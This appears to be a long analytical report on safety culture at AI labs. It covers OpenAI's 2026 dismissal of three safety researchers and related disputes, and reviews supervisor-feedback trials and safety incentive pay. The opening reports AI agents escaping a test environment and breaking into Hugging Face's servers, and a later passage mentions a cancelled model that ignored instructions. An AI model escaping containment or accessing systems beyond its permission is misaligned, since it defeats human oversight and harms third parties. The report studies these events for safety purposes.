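In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI allowed two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records of the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August.

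After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, OpenAI staff joined the public argument. Mikita Balesni, who worked on testing whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend, posted on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, who co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), warned that speeding towards self-improving AI was dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) collected these posts.

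On 12 September Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Later that month Brockman signed a voluntary accord at the White House, in which AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, reports both commitments.

OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that some of this involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, summarised the Journal's report that they had allegedly shared confidential information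 with an outside safety organisation.

A week later the three researchers posted a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

### What each of the three replied

Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* addresses each person's situation separately because the situations had little in common.

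Korbak replies that talking to METR was his job. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its internal policies during it. He says he made every effort to follow them as they stood, and that building trust required close contact. He added on X that OpenAI had told him only verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. Comparing his messages to METR with the rules in force when he sent each one would do much to settle his case.

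Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble, but some new designs might make this impossible. No company wants to give up such a design alone, so the work required long discussions with outsiders. Balesni says board members and top executives knew about it, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He also says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any company intellectual property. The main evidence would be the documents he sent and whatever his managers had approved.

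Wang's case is about her access to an executive's inbox, which she had been given for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not, and her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. It should be possible to check her account against access logs and her requests to IT, including whether she opened one such message or several.

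### What remains in dispute

OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies". The three say they worked within the norms of the time, some of which the company had not yet written down. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule about confidential information without having decided how it applies to an unprecedented investigation.

The company also told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If so, the letter leaves out something important. But OpenAI did not say publicly what the other violations were, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

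Rumours have added to the confusion. The three deny being the source of an article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their work. They had also heard an allegation about a shared board-level memo, but say the company never raised the allegation with them.

OpenAI's silence on the details is weak evidence, because employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal, and describing a leaked secret may spread it further. The letter is not a neutral record, because the three chose what to put in it.

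Three outspoken critics lost their jobs within a month of their posts, which looks suspicious. But people who work with outside evaluators are likely to be more outspoken than most staff and more often subject to rules about sharing information. Critics could therefore lose their jobs more often than other employees whether OpenAI was enforcing its rules impartially or wanted to punish them. It would help to know how OpenAI treated people in sales or product teams who mishandled equally sensitive information. If they only received warnings, the researchers' suspicion would be much harder to dismiss.

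### Why unclear rules discourage legitimate work

The letter's most important argument does not depend on who is right about the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that seemed normal last month can get someone fired this month, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. People who guess cautiously will avoid some legitimate work.

Researchers have enough money at stake to make this plausible. Suppose a dismissed researcher would lose $3 million in unvested shares, about two years of OpenAI's average stock-based pay. An email explaining a confusing log file to an evaluator might save the evaluator a week. If the researcher thinks there is a 1% chance of losing their job over the email, the expected cost of sending it is $30,000. Even at a 0.1% chance, the expected cost is $3,000, and the researcher is unlikely to earn anything extra for sending it.

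A strict rule can avoid this effect if it is clear. If OpenAI banned ten kinds of information and clearly allowed everything else, staff could share the rest without worrying. Under a vague rule with the same punishment, they also hold back information the company would be happy for them to share. This loss is hard to see because an evaluator may never find out that someone could have answered a question.

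Wang's account raises a similar problem about admitting mistakes. Suppose an employee who accidentally opens a confidential message has a 5% chance of getting caught if they say nothing. If the penalty is dismissal either way, admitting the mistake raises their chance of losing the job from 5% to 100%. An employee who thinks only of their job will admit it only if the expected penalty for admitting it is less than a twentieth of the penalty for getting caught. The IAEA's advisers saw this danger in harsh sanctions. They made an exception for repeated failings, so whether their advice supports OpenAI's decision depends on the further violations, which the company has not described.

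Nobody has published a measurement of the chilling effect. The three had left by the time they described it, so they were relying on what former colleagues told them, and they have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. OpenAI could check by counting how many questions its staff answered for outside evaluators before and after 1 October, and comparing any change with that in similar work that never involved outsiders, such as internal safety reviews. It could also survey staff anonymously about psychological safety, though people worried about their jobs may not believe it is anonymous.

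### What clear rules would have to say

OpenAI has good reasons to keep secrets, including some related to safety. Details of an unfixed weakness could help attackers, and a leaked model design could help a less careful competitor catch up. An executive's inbox may contain other employees' medical or disciplinary records. A company also can't exempt everyone who claims a safety motive from its confidentiality rules, because people would then use safety as an excuse for ordinary leaks.

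The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Rules that protect both the secrets and the work would have to answer several practical questions:

| What staff need to know | Example of a clear rule |
|---|---|
| What they may share | Incident logs and test results, but no unpublished model designs or passwords |
| With whom | Named evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement |
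| Who can allow an exception | The head of the investigation, in writing, within one working day |
| What an approval is worth | Nobody faces discipline for sharing what an approver allowed, even if the approval was a mistake |
| When a new rule applies | From the day staff receive it, never to earlier conduct |
| What happens after an accident | A first honest mistake brings no penalty if the person reports it within a day |
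| What leads to dismissal | Deliberate leaks, concealment, or repeated breaches after a written warning |

Going by their own accounts, the rule about approvals would have protected Balesni, the rule about start dates would have protected Korbak, and the rule about accidents would have protected Wang. If OpenAI's account is right, the same rules would have made its case easier to prove, because it could have pointed to a written warning.

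Rules like these have drawbacks. A day is a long time to wait for approval when AI agents are still loose on somebody's servers, so an emergency would need someone who can answer within minutes. The rules also won't cover every case. But most of the harm from a rule that is too strict or too generous is easy to correct once somebody notices it, whereas staff without rules have to guess, and may all guess differently.

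OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and an unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The three had feared the company would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of four organisations whose staff became "embedded assessors" at the company in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the access Altman had promised.

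### David Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in early October. His essay appeared within days of the dismissals but made a different complaint. Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. If he is right, hiring more conscientious people would not solve the problem.

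Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". A company that works this way releases or tests something, sees what goes wrong and fixes it, so it needs failures to learn. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarised his argument that such failures are inevitable and that their stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable.

Trial and error stays safe only while a lab reduces its failure rate faster than the damage from each failure grows. If a lab runs 50 risky tests a year and each has a 2% chance of going seriously wrong, the chance of at least one serious failure that year is 64%. If the lab learns enough from that failure to halve the failure rate in the next generation of models, but each failure does three times as much damage, the expected damage per test still rises by 50%.

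Robinson instead proposes copying the slow, careful planning and layers of backup used in nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Three independent safeguards that each miss one problem in ten will together miss only one in a thousand. Most of this benefit disappears if one wrong setting can switch off all three, so somebody has to look for such shared weaknesses before the test begins.

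The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers understand reactor failures much better than anyone understands how a new AI model might fail, and developers can't plan for a behaviour that nobody has imagined. The nuclear industry also learned much from its own accidents. But these are reasons to run small experiments behind strong barriers, and an agent that reaches another company's servers has already got past the barriers.

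OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures would add some of the layers that Robinson wanted, but the reply does not address his complaint about pace.

That same week, OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that often ignored instructions. It released a different model at its developer conference instead. This shows that the company can give up a launch when a test goes badly. It is a fairly easy case, though, because customers would not have wanted a model that ignores instructions either.

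### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes both accounts and adds that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

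The dispute is partly about what counts as a team. In both accounts, senior people in existing teams take charge of separate subjects, such as biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI said that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times reported that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

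Spreading the work out could help, because a specialist who sits with the people building a model may notice a problem sooner. It could also leave gaps between subjects. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving other AI systems may be more dangerous than either specialist's report suggests, so somebody has to combine the two reports.

If Jain decides the ratings in the specialists' performance reviews, their pay may still not depend on launches, whatever the company calls the arrangement, but it probably does if a product manager with a launch date decides them. The published accounts give the reporting line but do not show who rates the specialists.

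### Did open dissent change OpenAI's policies?

Many OpenAI staff have also objected openly without losing their jobs. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. According to the three dismissed researchers' letter, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, about a third of the total and roughly a tenth of OpenAI's staff if the company still had about 4,000 employees.

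Signing a letter with 393 colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, because a company can't easily dismiss a tenth of its staff, and competitors would be glad to hire them. The number of signatures is therefore evidence that many employees were worried and felt able to say so together, but it is weaker evidence that one of them would tell a manager that next week's test is unsafe.

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) described several changes that followed pressure from staff. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators.

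The most sought-after researchers can get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep these researchers. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company on policy.

OpenAI disagreed about the cause. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its technology and how fast that is advancing. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to public anger and the safety incidents, and that they wanted to shape regulation they now considered inevitable. These pressures all grew during the same summer, so the timing doesn't show which of them had an effect. Employees also have a reason to claim credit, and the company has a reason not to appear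 to give in to them.

The cancelled donation is the easiest change to trace to staff, because researchers had objected to that particular group, though bad publicity alone could have been enough. The White House accord is hard to trace to staff, because executives from Nvidia and Meta also signed it, and neither company appears in Curi's account of staff pressure.

Few employees have the bargaining power of a famous scientist, who may be able to change the company's position on a bill. A junior evaluator can't even get a test postponed. Curi said the October dismissals signalled a limit to the dissent OpenAI would accept. OpenAI rejects that interpretation, and its staff have to decide which one to believe.

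### What the company has said about reviews

Dismissal is the most visible way to punish someone who speaks up, but a manager can also give them a lower rating, a smaller share award or a duller project, and they may never be sure why. In the statements and memo that NPR and ABC News quoted in October, OpenAI promised not to dismiss people for raising concerns. The quoted passages do not mention ratings or promotion, or whether reviewers should give credit for reporting a fault or delaying a launch.

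OpenAI could use its own records to check whether employees' criticism hurts their careers. If it knows the names of the 394 signatories, it can compare their promotions in the following year with those of colleagues at the same level in similar jobs. If 20% of those colleagues are promoted, about 79 signatories should be too, and a figure as low as 59 would be unlikely to occur by chance. Signatories might differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the company should also check whether they were promoted at the usual rate before July 2026.

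## Trials of supervisor feedback and studies of error reporting

At Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, too much changed at once to isolate the effect of any one change. Researchers have run better controlled tests in factories of one part of team culture, the everyday conversations between workers and their immediate boss. They gave some supervisors feedback on how often they talked about safety, then checked whether the workers became more careful.

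### Zohar's first trial

Dov Zohar, who had introduced the concept of safety climate, tested supervisor feedback at a metal processing plant. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), interviewers repeatedly asked workers about conversations with their supervisor. Each week, supervisors in the feedback groups learned how often they had discussed safety. The section managers above them saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had high priority. The section managers also learned to do the interviews so that the feedback could continue after the researchers left.

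*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports a trial of supervisor feedback in 18 work groups, with another 18 as a comparison and about 190 workers on each side. The share of conversations that dealt with safety rose from 9% to an average of 58% in the feedback groups and did not change in the comparison groups. Earplug use and safety climate scores also improved in the feedback groups, and minor injuries became less common.

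In a later review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) estimated that the odds of a minor injury in the feedback groups were a quarter of those in the comparison groups. If 20% of comparison workers had such an injury, about 6% of workers with feedback would, with a plausible range of 3% to 13%. The reviewers called the assignment of groups "quasi-random", so it was close to random but not fully random.

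Zohar counted injuries serious enough to justify a visit to the infirmary. Some workers may have stayed away because they didn't want to disappoint a supervisor who now often talked about safety, while others may have gone more readily. Earplug use is a helpful measure here because observers can see it without relying on workers' reports.

### Three more factories

Zohar and Gil Luria then repeated the method in an oil refinery and two food plants. They measured conversations and behaviour for two months, gave feedback for three months and kept measuring for another four. Workers filled in a short form about their supervisor's latest remarks, and trained observers walked through the halls with a checklist of up to seven behaviours that the plant's experts had chosen.

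Every two weeks, section managers told each supervisor how they compared with the others on a process measure that came from the people the supervisors managed. Zohar and Luria asked the managers to run these meetings like performance appraisals, discussing the reasons for success or failure and setting a goal for the next two weeks.

| Plant | Workers / supervisors | Conversations about safety | Unsafe behaviour |
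|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery | 121 / 13 | From 25–35% to 65–70% | From 20–30% to near zero |
| Pasta and baked goods | 248 / 23 | From 54% to 68% | From 16% to near zero |
| Dairy products | 187 / 13 | From 15% to nearly 50% | Down to about 30% |

At the refinery and the dairy, supervisors kept talking more about safety after the feedback stopped. The researchers took this as a sign that managers had permanently changed what they expected of supervisors. But workers were still filling in the forms during those months, so supervisors knew that someone was still tracking how much they talked about safety.

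None of the three plants had a comparison group. Zohar and Luria reported correlations of mostly around −0.8 between safety talk and unsafe behaviour, but any two things that change steadily over the same months will correlate strongly. The baked-goods plant also had a new majority shareholder known for its emphasis on safety.

Workers at the dairy were supposed to keep the doors shut, which meant stopping a cart or forklift twice at every door, and many jammed them open instead. This habit improved least, and at the end workers were still jamming doors open about 40% of the time. A driver who passes 60 doors a day would lose 20 minutes if each took 20 seconds. A supervisor's approval seems more likely to persuade people to accept a small inconvenience than a large one. At an AI lab, it might persuade an engineer to record the settings of a test, but do less to persuade a team to postpone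 a release by a month.

### A randomised trial

The best-designed of these studies is Zohar and Polachek (2014), *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*. It took place at a company that builds sections of large metal structures, with 364 workers in 26 teams. A random number generator chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback. One of them was about to retire and refused, so his team swapped places with a randomly chosen comparison team.

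Students phoned seven to nine workers per team at random moments and asked how much their supervisor had seemed to care about safety, speed and teamwork when they last spoke. Each call took a few minutes. A graduate student with about an hour's training then showed the supervisor a bar chart of the answers, and the supervisor set a target for each bar. Each supervisor had two of these sessions, six weeks apart, lasting 30 to 45 minutes each. The researchers also phoned workers in the comparison teams, but those teams' supervisors didn't see any results until the end.

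| Measure (scale) | Teams with feedback | Comparison teams |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stressed safety (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Supervisor stressed speed (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' account of their own safe conduct (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Auditors' score for protection against hazards (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

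The auditors' scores are the most convincing, because the auditors were two outside consultants who did not know which teams had received feedback. Workers' answers are less convincing, because everyone knew the project was about safety, and people whose supervisor has just started to care about safety may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

Reported safe conduct also improved in the comparison teams, by 0.18 points compared with 0.39 in the feedback teams. The researchers thought that hearing about the project and answering questions had made the comparison workers more careful. Without comparison teams, they would have attributed the whole 0.39-point improvement to the feedback, although nearly half as much improvement occurred without it. The same effect may explain some of the improvement at the three earlier plants and part of the nine-point rise in engineers' sentiment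 that Microsoft reported.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The audit score rose by 1.9 points more in the feedback teams than in the others, about one and a half times the typical spread between scores. That is a surprisingly large effect for two short meetings, and 26 teams in one plant are a small sample. The published ratings for teamwork include averages below 1 on a scale that starts at 1, so either those figures contain an error or the researchers scored teamwork differently. The researchers also did not measure output, even though supervisors seemed to care much less about speed than before. They had planned to return after a year, but the company changed hands and they never did. Casual conversations suggested that the effect had lasted for at least some participants.

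### What workers learn from a supervisor's questions

Zohar's explanation is that taking care requires time or effort right away and usually brings no visible benefit. A worker who skips a precaution saves ten minutes and almost certainly goes home unhurt. People therefore drift towards shortcuts even when their own bodies are at risk. Zohar (2016) reported in *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries* that in 413 high-risk work groups, only 19% of daily discussions dealt with safety as the companies' own rules required.

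The supervisor's reaction can change this calculation because it comes quickly, and workers watch it most closely when safety and speed conflict. In Zohar's example, they want to know whether Joe got a reward for breaking some safety rules to meet a deadline. Workers compare experiences and come to agree on what is likely to happen to someone who is careful. That shared expectation is the team's safety climate, which can be good or bad.

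Workers learn very little from a reminder to "work safely" at the end of a conversation about deadlines. Zohar and Polachek wanted supervisors to discuss safety and deadlines together, for instance by mentioning the most important safety rule for the job they are trying to speed up. A manager at an AI lab who asks "When will the evaluation be finished?" is asking about speed. By asking "If the settings turn out to be wrong, how long do you need to rerun it?", the manager shows the engineer that a rerun is acceptable.

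Two studies of existing teams support this account. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (Zohar and Luria, 2004) found that supervisors who gave priority to safety had teams with better safety climates. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that the climate of a whole organisation affected workers' behaviour only through the climate of their own group. Climates also differed between groups in the same company, because supervisors had some freedom in how they applied its procedures. If software companies work the same way, Satya Nadella's instruction to put security first affected Microsoft engineers mainly through how their managers applied it.

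The trials don't separate the effects of social expectations from those of rewards. Zohar argues that a supervisor's recognition matters partly because it predicts later decisions about pay and promotion. In the multitask model, a supervisor who talks more about safety and less about speed may be raising the incentive weight on safety and lowering the weight on speed, even if the formal pay scheme doesn't change.

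### Weaker results from other researchers

Much of the good evidence comes from Zohar and his collaborators. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn counted only a handful of studies that had tried to improve safety climate (*Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*). *Effects of a Workplace Intervention Targeting Psychosocial Risk Factors* notes that little is known about such efforts beyond the work on supervisors by Zohar's group.

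Pete Kines and colleagues in Denmark had less success. They gave construction foremen feedback on their conversations about safety every two weeks for 26 weeks. According to a review by Dyreborg and colleagues, only one aspect of safety climate improved, in one of the two groups, and at follow-up the comparison group was very slightly ahead. In a later study, six metalworking firms held meetings between managers and workers and coached their leaders. Their average safety score rose more than that of eight comparison firms, but the difference could have been due to chance. Kines is one of the review's eleven authors, so the reviewers had no obvious motive to play down this kind of work.

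They concluded that there was limited evidence for a "little" to "moderate" effect. Their discussion of climate studies omits Zohar and Polachek's trial, which would have made the evidence look stronger. Even so, they found that physical changes that remove a hazard work better than attempts to change behaviour, especially when nobody has to decide to use them. An equivalent in AI development would be software that rejects any evaluation run with the wrong settings. A manager's attitude would still matter wherever the work calls for judgement.

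### Does a good climate prevent injuries?

Many more studies have compared safety climate with injuries without trying to change either. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined their results in a meta-analysis. Groups of workers with a better safety climate tended to have fewer injuries later. The correlation was −0.24, which means that differences in climate account for about 6% of the variation in injuries between groups.

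Beus and colleagues found a slightly stronger correlation, −0.29, in studies where the injuries came first. Each estimate comes from about ten samples, which is too few to show which correlation is really stronger. But the second is a reason to interpret the first with care, because workers who have seen a colleague get hurt may conclude that their managers don't care about safety. And if old machinery causes both the injuries and the workers' resentment, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

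Results also depend on what the survey asks. Many surveys ask how dangerous the job is, and a roofer with an excellent employer may truthfully answer "very". Such questions inflated the correlation between survey scores and past injuries. The best predictor of later injuries was whether workers thought their managers were committed to safety (a correlation of −0.30), which fits Zohar's account.

Climate appears to be more closely related to conduct than to injuries. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found that workers' knowledge and motivation were most strongly related to safe conduct, closely followed by climate. Part of the link between climate and conduct may come from asking the same people about both. Before the feedback in Zohar and Polachek's trial, climate correlated at 0.42 to 0.51 with workers' own accounts of their conduct, but only at 0.28 to 0.33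 with the auditors' scores.

Cause and effect are still hard to separate in newer and larger studies. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* covered 17,627 American firefighters. Each extra point on a scale of supervisors' support for safety was associated with 5% lower odds of injury, but the firefighters were reporting injuries from the previous twelve months. Support might have prevented injuries, or injured firefighters might have rated their supervisors more harshly.

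A lab should therefore not treat a better survey score as proof that its staff have become more careful. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, which surveyed factory workers twice, a year apart, found that the size of a change in climate scores need not match the size of the change in behaviour. Paying for higher scores would make them even less reliable. Zohar describes a scheme at a chemicals company that surveyed its subcontractors' workers every month, set a goal of 10% improvement per quarter and offered a 10% annual bonus. A subcontractor could earn the bonus by making the work safer or by telling workers which answers to give.

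### When more reported errors are good news

Injury counts can also make a team with a bad climate look safe, because its members may hide their injuries. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit which suggested that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus for a low injury count.

Amy Edmondson ran into the same difficulty in hospitals, in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected well-led nursing units to make fewer medication errors, but across eight units in two hospitals, those with better-rated leadership had higher recorded error rates. A second researcher, who did not know those rates, then observed the units and interviewed staff. Nurses in some units discussed mistakes openly, while those in others expected to get into trouble for them. The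 open units tended to have more recorded errors.

The most likely explanation is that nurses in the open units reported more of the errors they made. Edmondson could not show that the open units were safer, because she had only eight units and no independent count of all errors. But the study gives strong reason not to rank teams by the number of problems they report.

Suppose that an AI lab has 100 incidents in one year, such as an agent using a password it should not have used, and that staff report 20% of them. The lab then makes it safer to speak up and also fixes some of the causes. The next year there are 70 incidents, and staff report half:

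| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 100 | 70 |
| Incidents that staff report | 20 | 35 |
| Incidents that a separate check of the logs finds | 40 | 28 |
| Incidents that appear in both | 8 | 14 |

Reported incidents rise by 75% even though actual incidents fall by 30%. A director who saw only the reports would think the lab had become more dangerous, and a manager who wanted to please that director would discourage reporting.

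The lab never sees the top row, but it can estimate it from the other three. In the first year, staff had reported 8 of the 40 incidents that the log check found, or 20%. If they report about 20% of all incidents, their 20 reports imply a total of 100. The general formula is:

total ≈ (staff reports × incidents found by the check) / incidents found by both

For the second year, this gives an estimate of 35 × 28 / 14 = 70 incidents. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that the log check is no more likely to find incidents that staff report than those they don't. If staff and the log check both mainly catch obvious incidents, the estimate will be too low. The estimates can still show a trend if that bias stays about the same from year to year.

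The same problem affects the evidence on supervisors. Zohar's first trial understated the benefit of feedback if feedback made workers more willing to report injuries, and overstated it if feedback made them hide injuries.

### Can a company install a safety culture?

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey objected to the idea of engineering a safety culture. In Silbey's view, culture emerges from what people do together, and those people have different interests and unequal power, so a company can't install it. Programmes to improve it often concentrate on the attitudes of the lowest-ranking workers, who have the least say over budgets, staffing and deadlines.

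In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to AI. They argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives around a model, and that companies can improve it but never solve it. Their examples include the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the weakness, but the organisations did not put together what these people knew, and a supervisor's good questions are little use if the answers don't reach the people deciding whether to launch.

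The trials were too limited in scope to refute this. They changed how often supervisors mentioned safety and what workers concluded from it, but nobody tried to alter the company's deeper assumptions. Dyreborg and colleagues found no study of changing safety culture that was good enough to include. But two short meetings apparently improved what blind auditors saw on the factory floor, which is evidence against a stronger claim some readers might take from Silbey, that managers' deliberate efforts achieve nothing.

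Silbey's point about power also fits some of the details. In the first trial and the three factories, the supervisors' own bosses took part. The researchers thought this was essential because a supervisor who is accountable only for output will go back to talking about output. Zohar and Polachek gave feedback only to the lowest level of management and listed this as a weakness of their study. At a frontier lab, a team leader could ask about odd test results every week and still have to meet a launch date set by a director who never asks about them.

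Kroll and colleagues recommend changes higher up, including senior posts for safety staff, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. These recommendations are plausible, but they rest on studies of past disasters. Researchers who know that a disaster happened can always find ignored warnings, and it is harder to know how often safe organisations ignored similar warnings.

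### From factories to AI teams

None of these trials took place in a software company or an AI lab, and there seem to be no published trials from either. The study closest to office work, which Zohar summarised in 2016, covered 28 hospital wards and 445 nurses. In wards whose managers received feedback on their safety messages, the patient safety climate improved compared with the other wards. Nurses, like AI developers, mostly protect other people rather than themselves, and their mistakes are harder to see than a worker's failure to wear earplugs.

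AI teams differ from factory crews in ways that would probably weaken the effect. An observer can count jammed doors while walking past, but may need a day to find out whether an engineer chose the right settings for an evaluation. Harm from a missed problem may appear months later, or in another company's product. Engineers also talk with their managers less often. A factory supervisor who talks to a worker every workday has about 60 chances in twelve weeks to show that priorities have changed, while a manager who meets an engineer once a week would need more than a year to have as many.

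The bigger obstacle is that AI developers agree on few precautions. The factory experts could agree on a short list of safe behaviours before the feedback began, but more talk about safety will not produce such a list for AI. Feedback could even push managers towards whatever topics are easiest to mention. A lab would do best to start with practices that nearly everyone accepts, such as recording test settings, rerunning a botched evaluation and following up unexplained results.

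A safety climate survey for an AI lab would need its own questions. Zohar found that a climate survey written for long-haul truck drivers explained about twice as much of the variation in their safe conduct as a general one did. One item in the drivers' survey covered whether the dispatcher overlooks discrepancies in the driver's log if the delivery is on time. An AI lab could ask whether a manager overlooks an unexplained test result if the model ships on time.

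A lab with 60 development teams could run a trial at little cost. It would randomly assign 30 of them to a feedback group, then send a few engineers in every team a two-minute questionnaire after a meeting with their manager. Only the managers in the feedback group would see the answers. Reviewers who did not know which teams were in that group would then check a random sample of each team's evaluation records for wrong settings and unexplained results. They would repeat the check after a year to provide the follow-up that Zohar and Polachek lost.

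The lab would have to decide whether the managers' own bosses see the feedback. They saw it in the 2003 study, while the researchers kept it confidential in the 2014 trial. Supervisors changed in both, so the method seems to work even when the feedback is confidential. Confidentiality also removes one reason to game the feedback. A manager whose rating depended on the answers could learn to end every meeting with a remark about safety while still promoting the people who ship first.

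## Pay tied to safety results: injuries, banks and Boeing

The supervisors in Zohar's trials earned no extra money for talking about safety. Factories, banks and Boeing have tied pay to safety results, either by paying staff extra when few people get hurt or by withholding pay when something goes wrong. They have done this for long enough to show how staff respond.

### Prizes for low injury counts

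In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. Workers there earned bonuses for low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that they feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office for Congress, opens with this case. Nobody has shown that the bonus contributed to the explosion. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which have different causes from explosions, so workers can earn the bonus for years while a disaster becomes more likely.

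The review distinguishes two kinds of scheme. Rate-based schemes pay workers when few injuries are reported, for example $100 each after a year with none. Behaviour-based schemes pay for safety conduct, such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement. GAO estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers had a rate-based scheme in 2010 and 14% a behaviour-based one. Some employers had their own reason to want low numbers, because customers asked to see their injury rates. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those who had been asked ran a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of the others.

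Team prizes add pressure from colleagues. Suppose ten people will each get $100 if none of them reports an injury this year. A worker who reports a sprained wrist in December loses $100 and costs each of the other nine $100 too, so the worker is under pressure to hide the injury even if nobody makes a threat.

There is little evidence that such prizes suppress reports. GAO found six American studies of incentive schemes from 2001 to 2011, and only two examined reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on what workers remembered or believed, and one covered only behaviour-based schemes. Three others found fewer injuries, but the records would look the same if workers were hiding injuries. One of those three examined rate-based and behaviour-based schemes separately and found a lower injury rate only with behaviour-based rewards. Several experts GAO interviewed thought that rate-based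 prizes discouraged reporting, but researchers can seldom check this because they cannot see workers' medical records.

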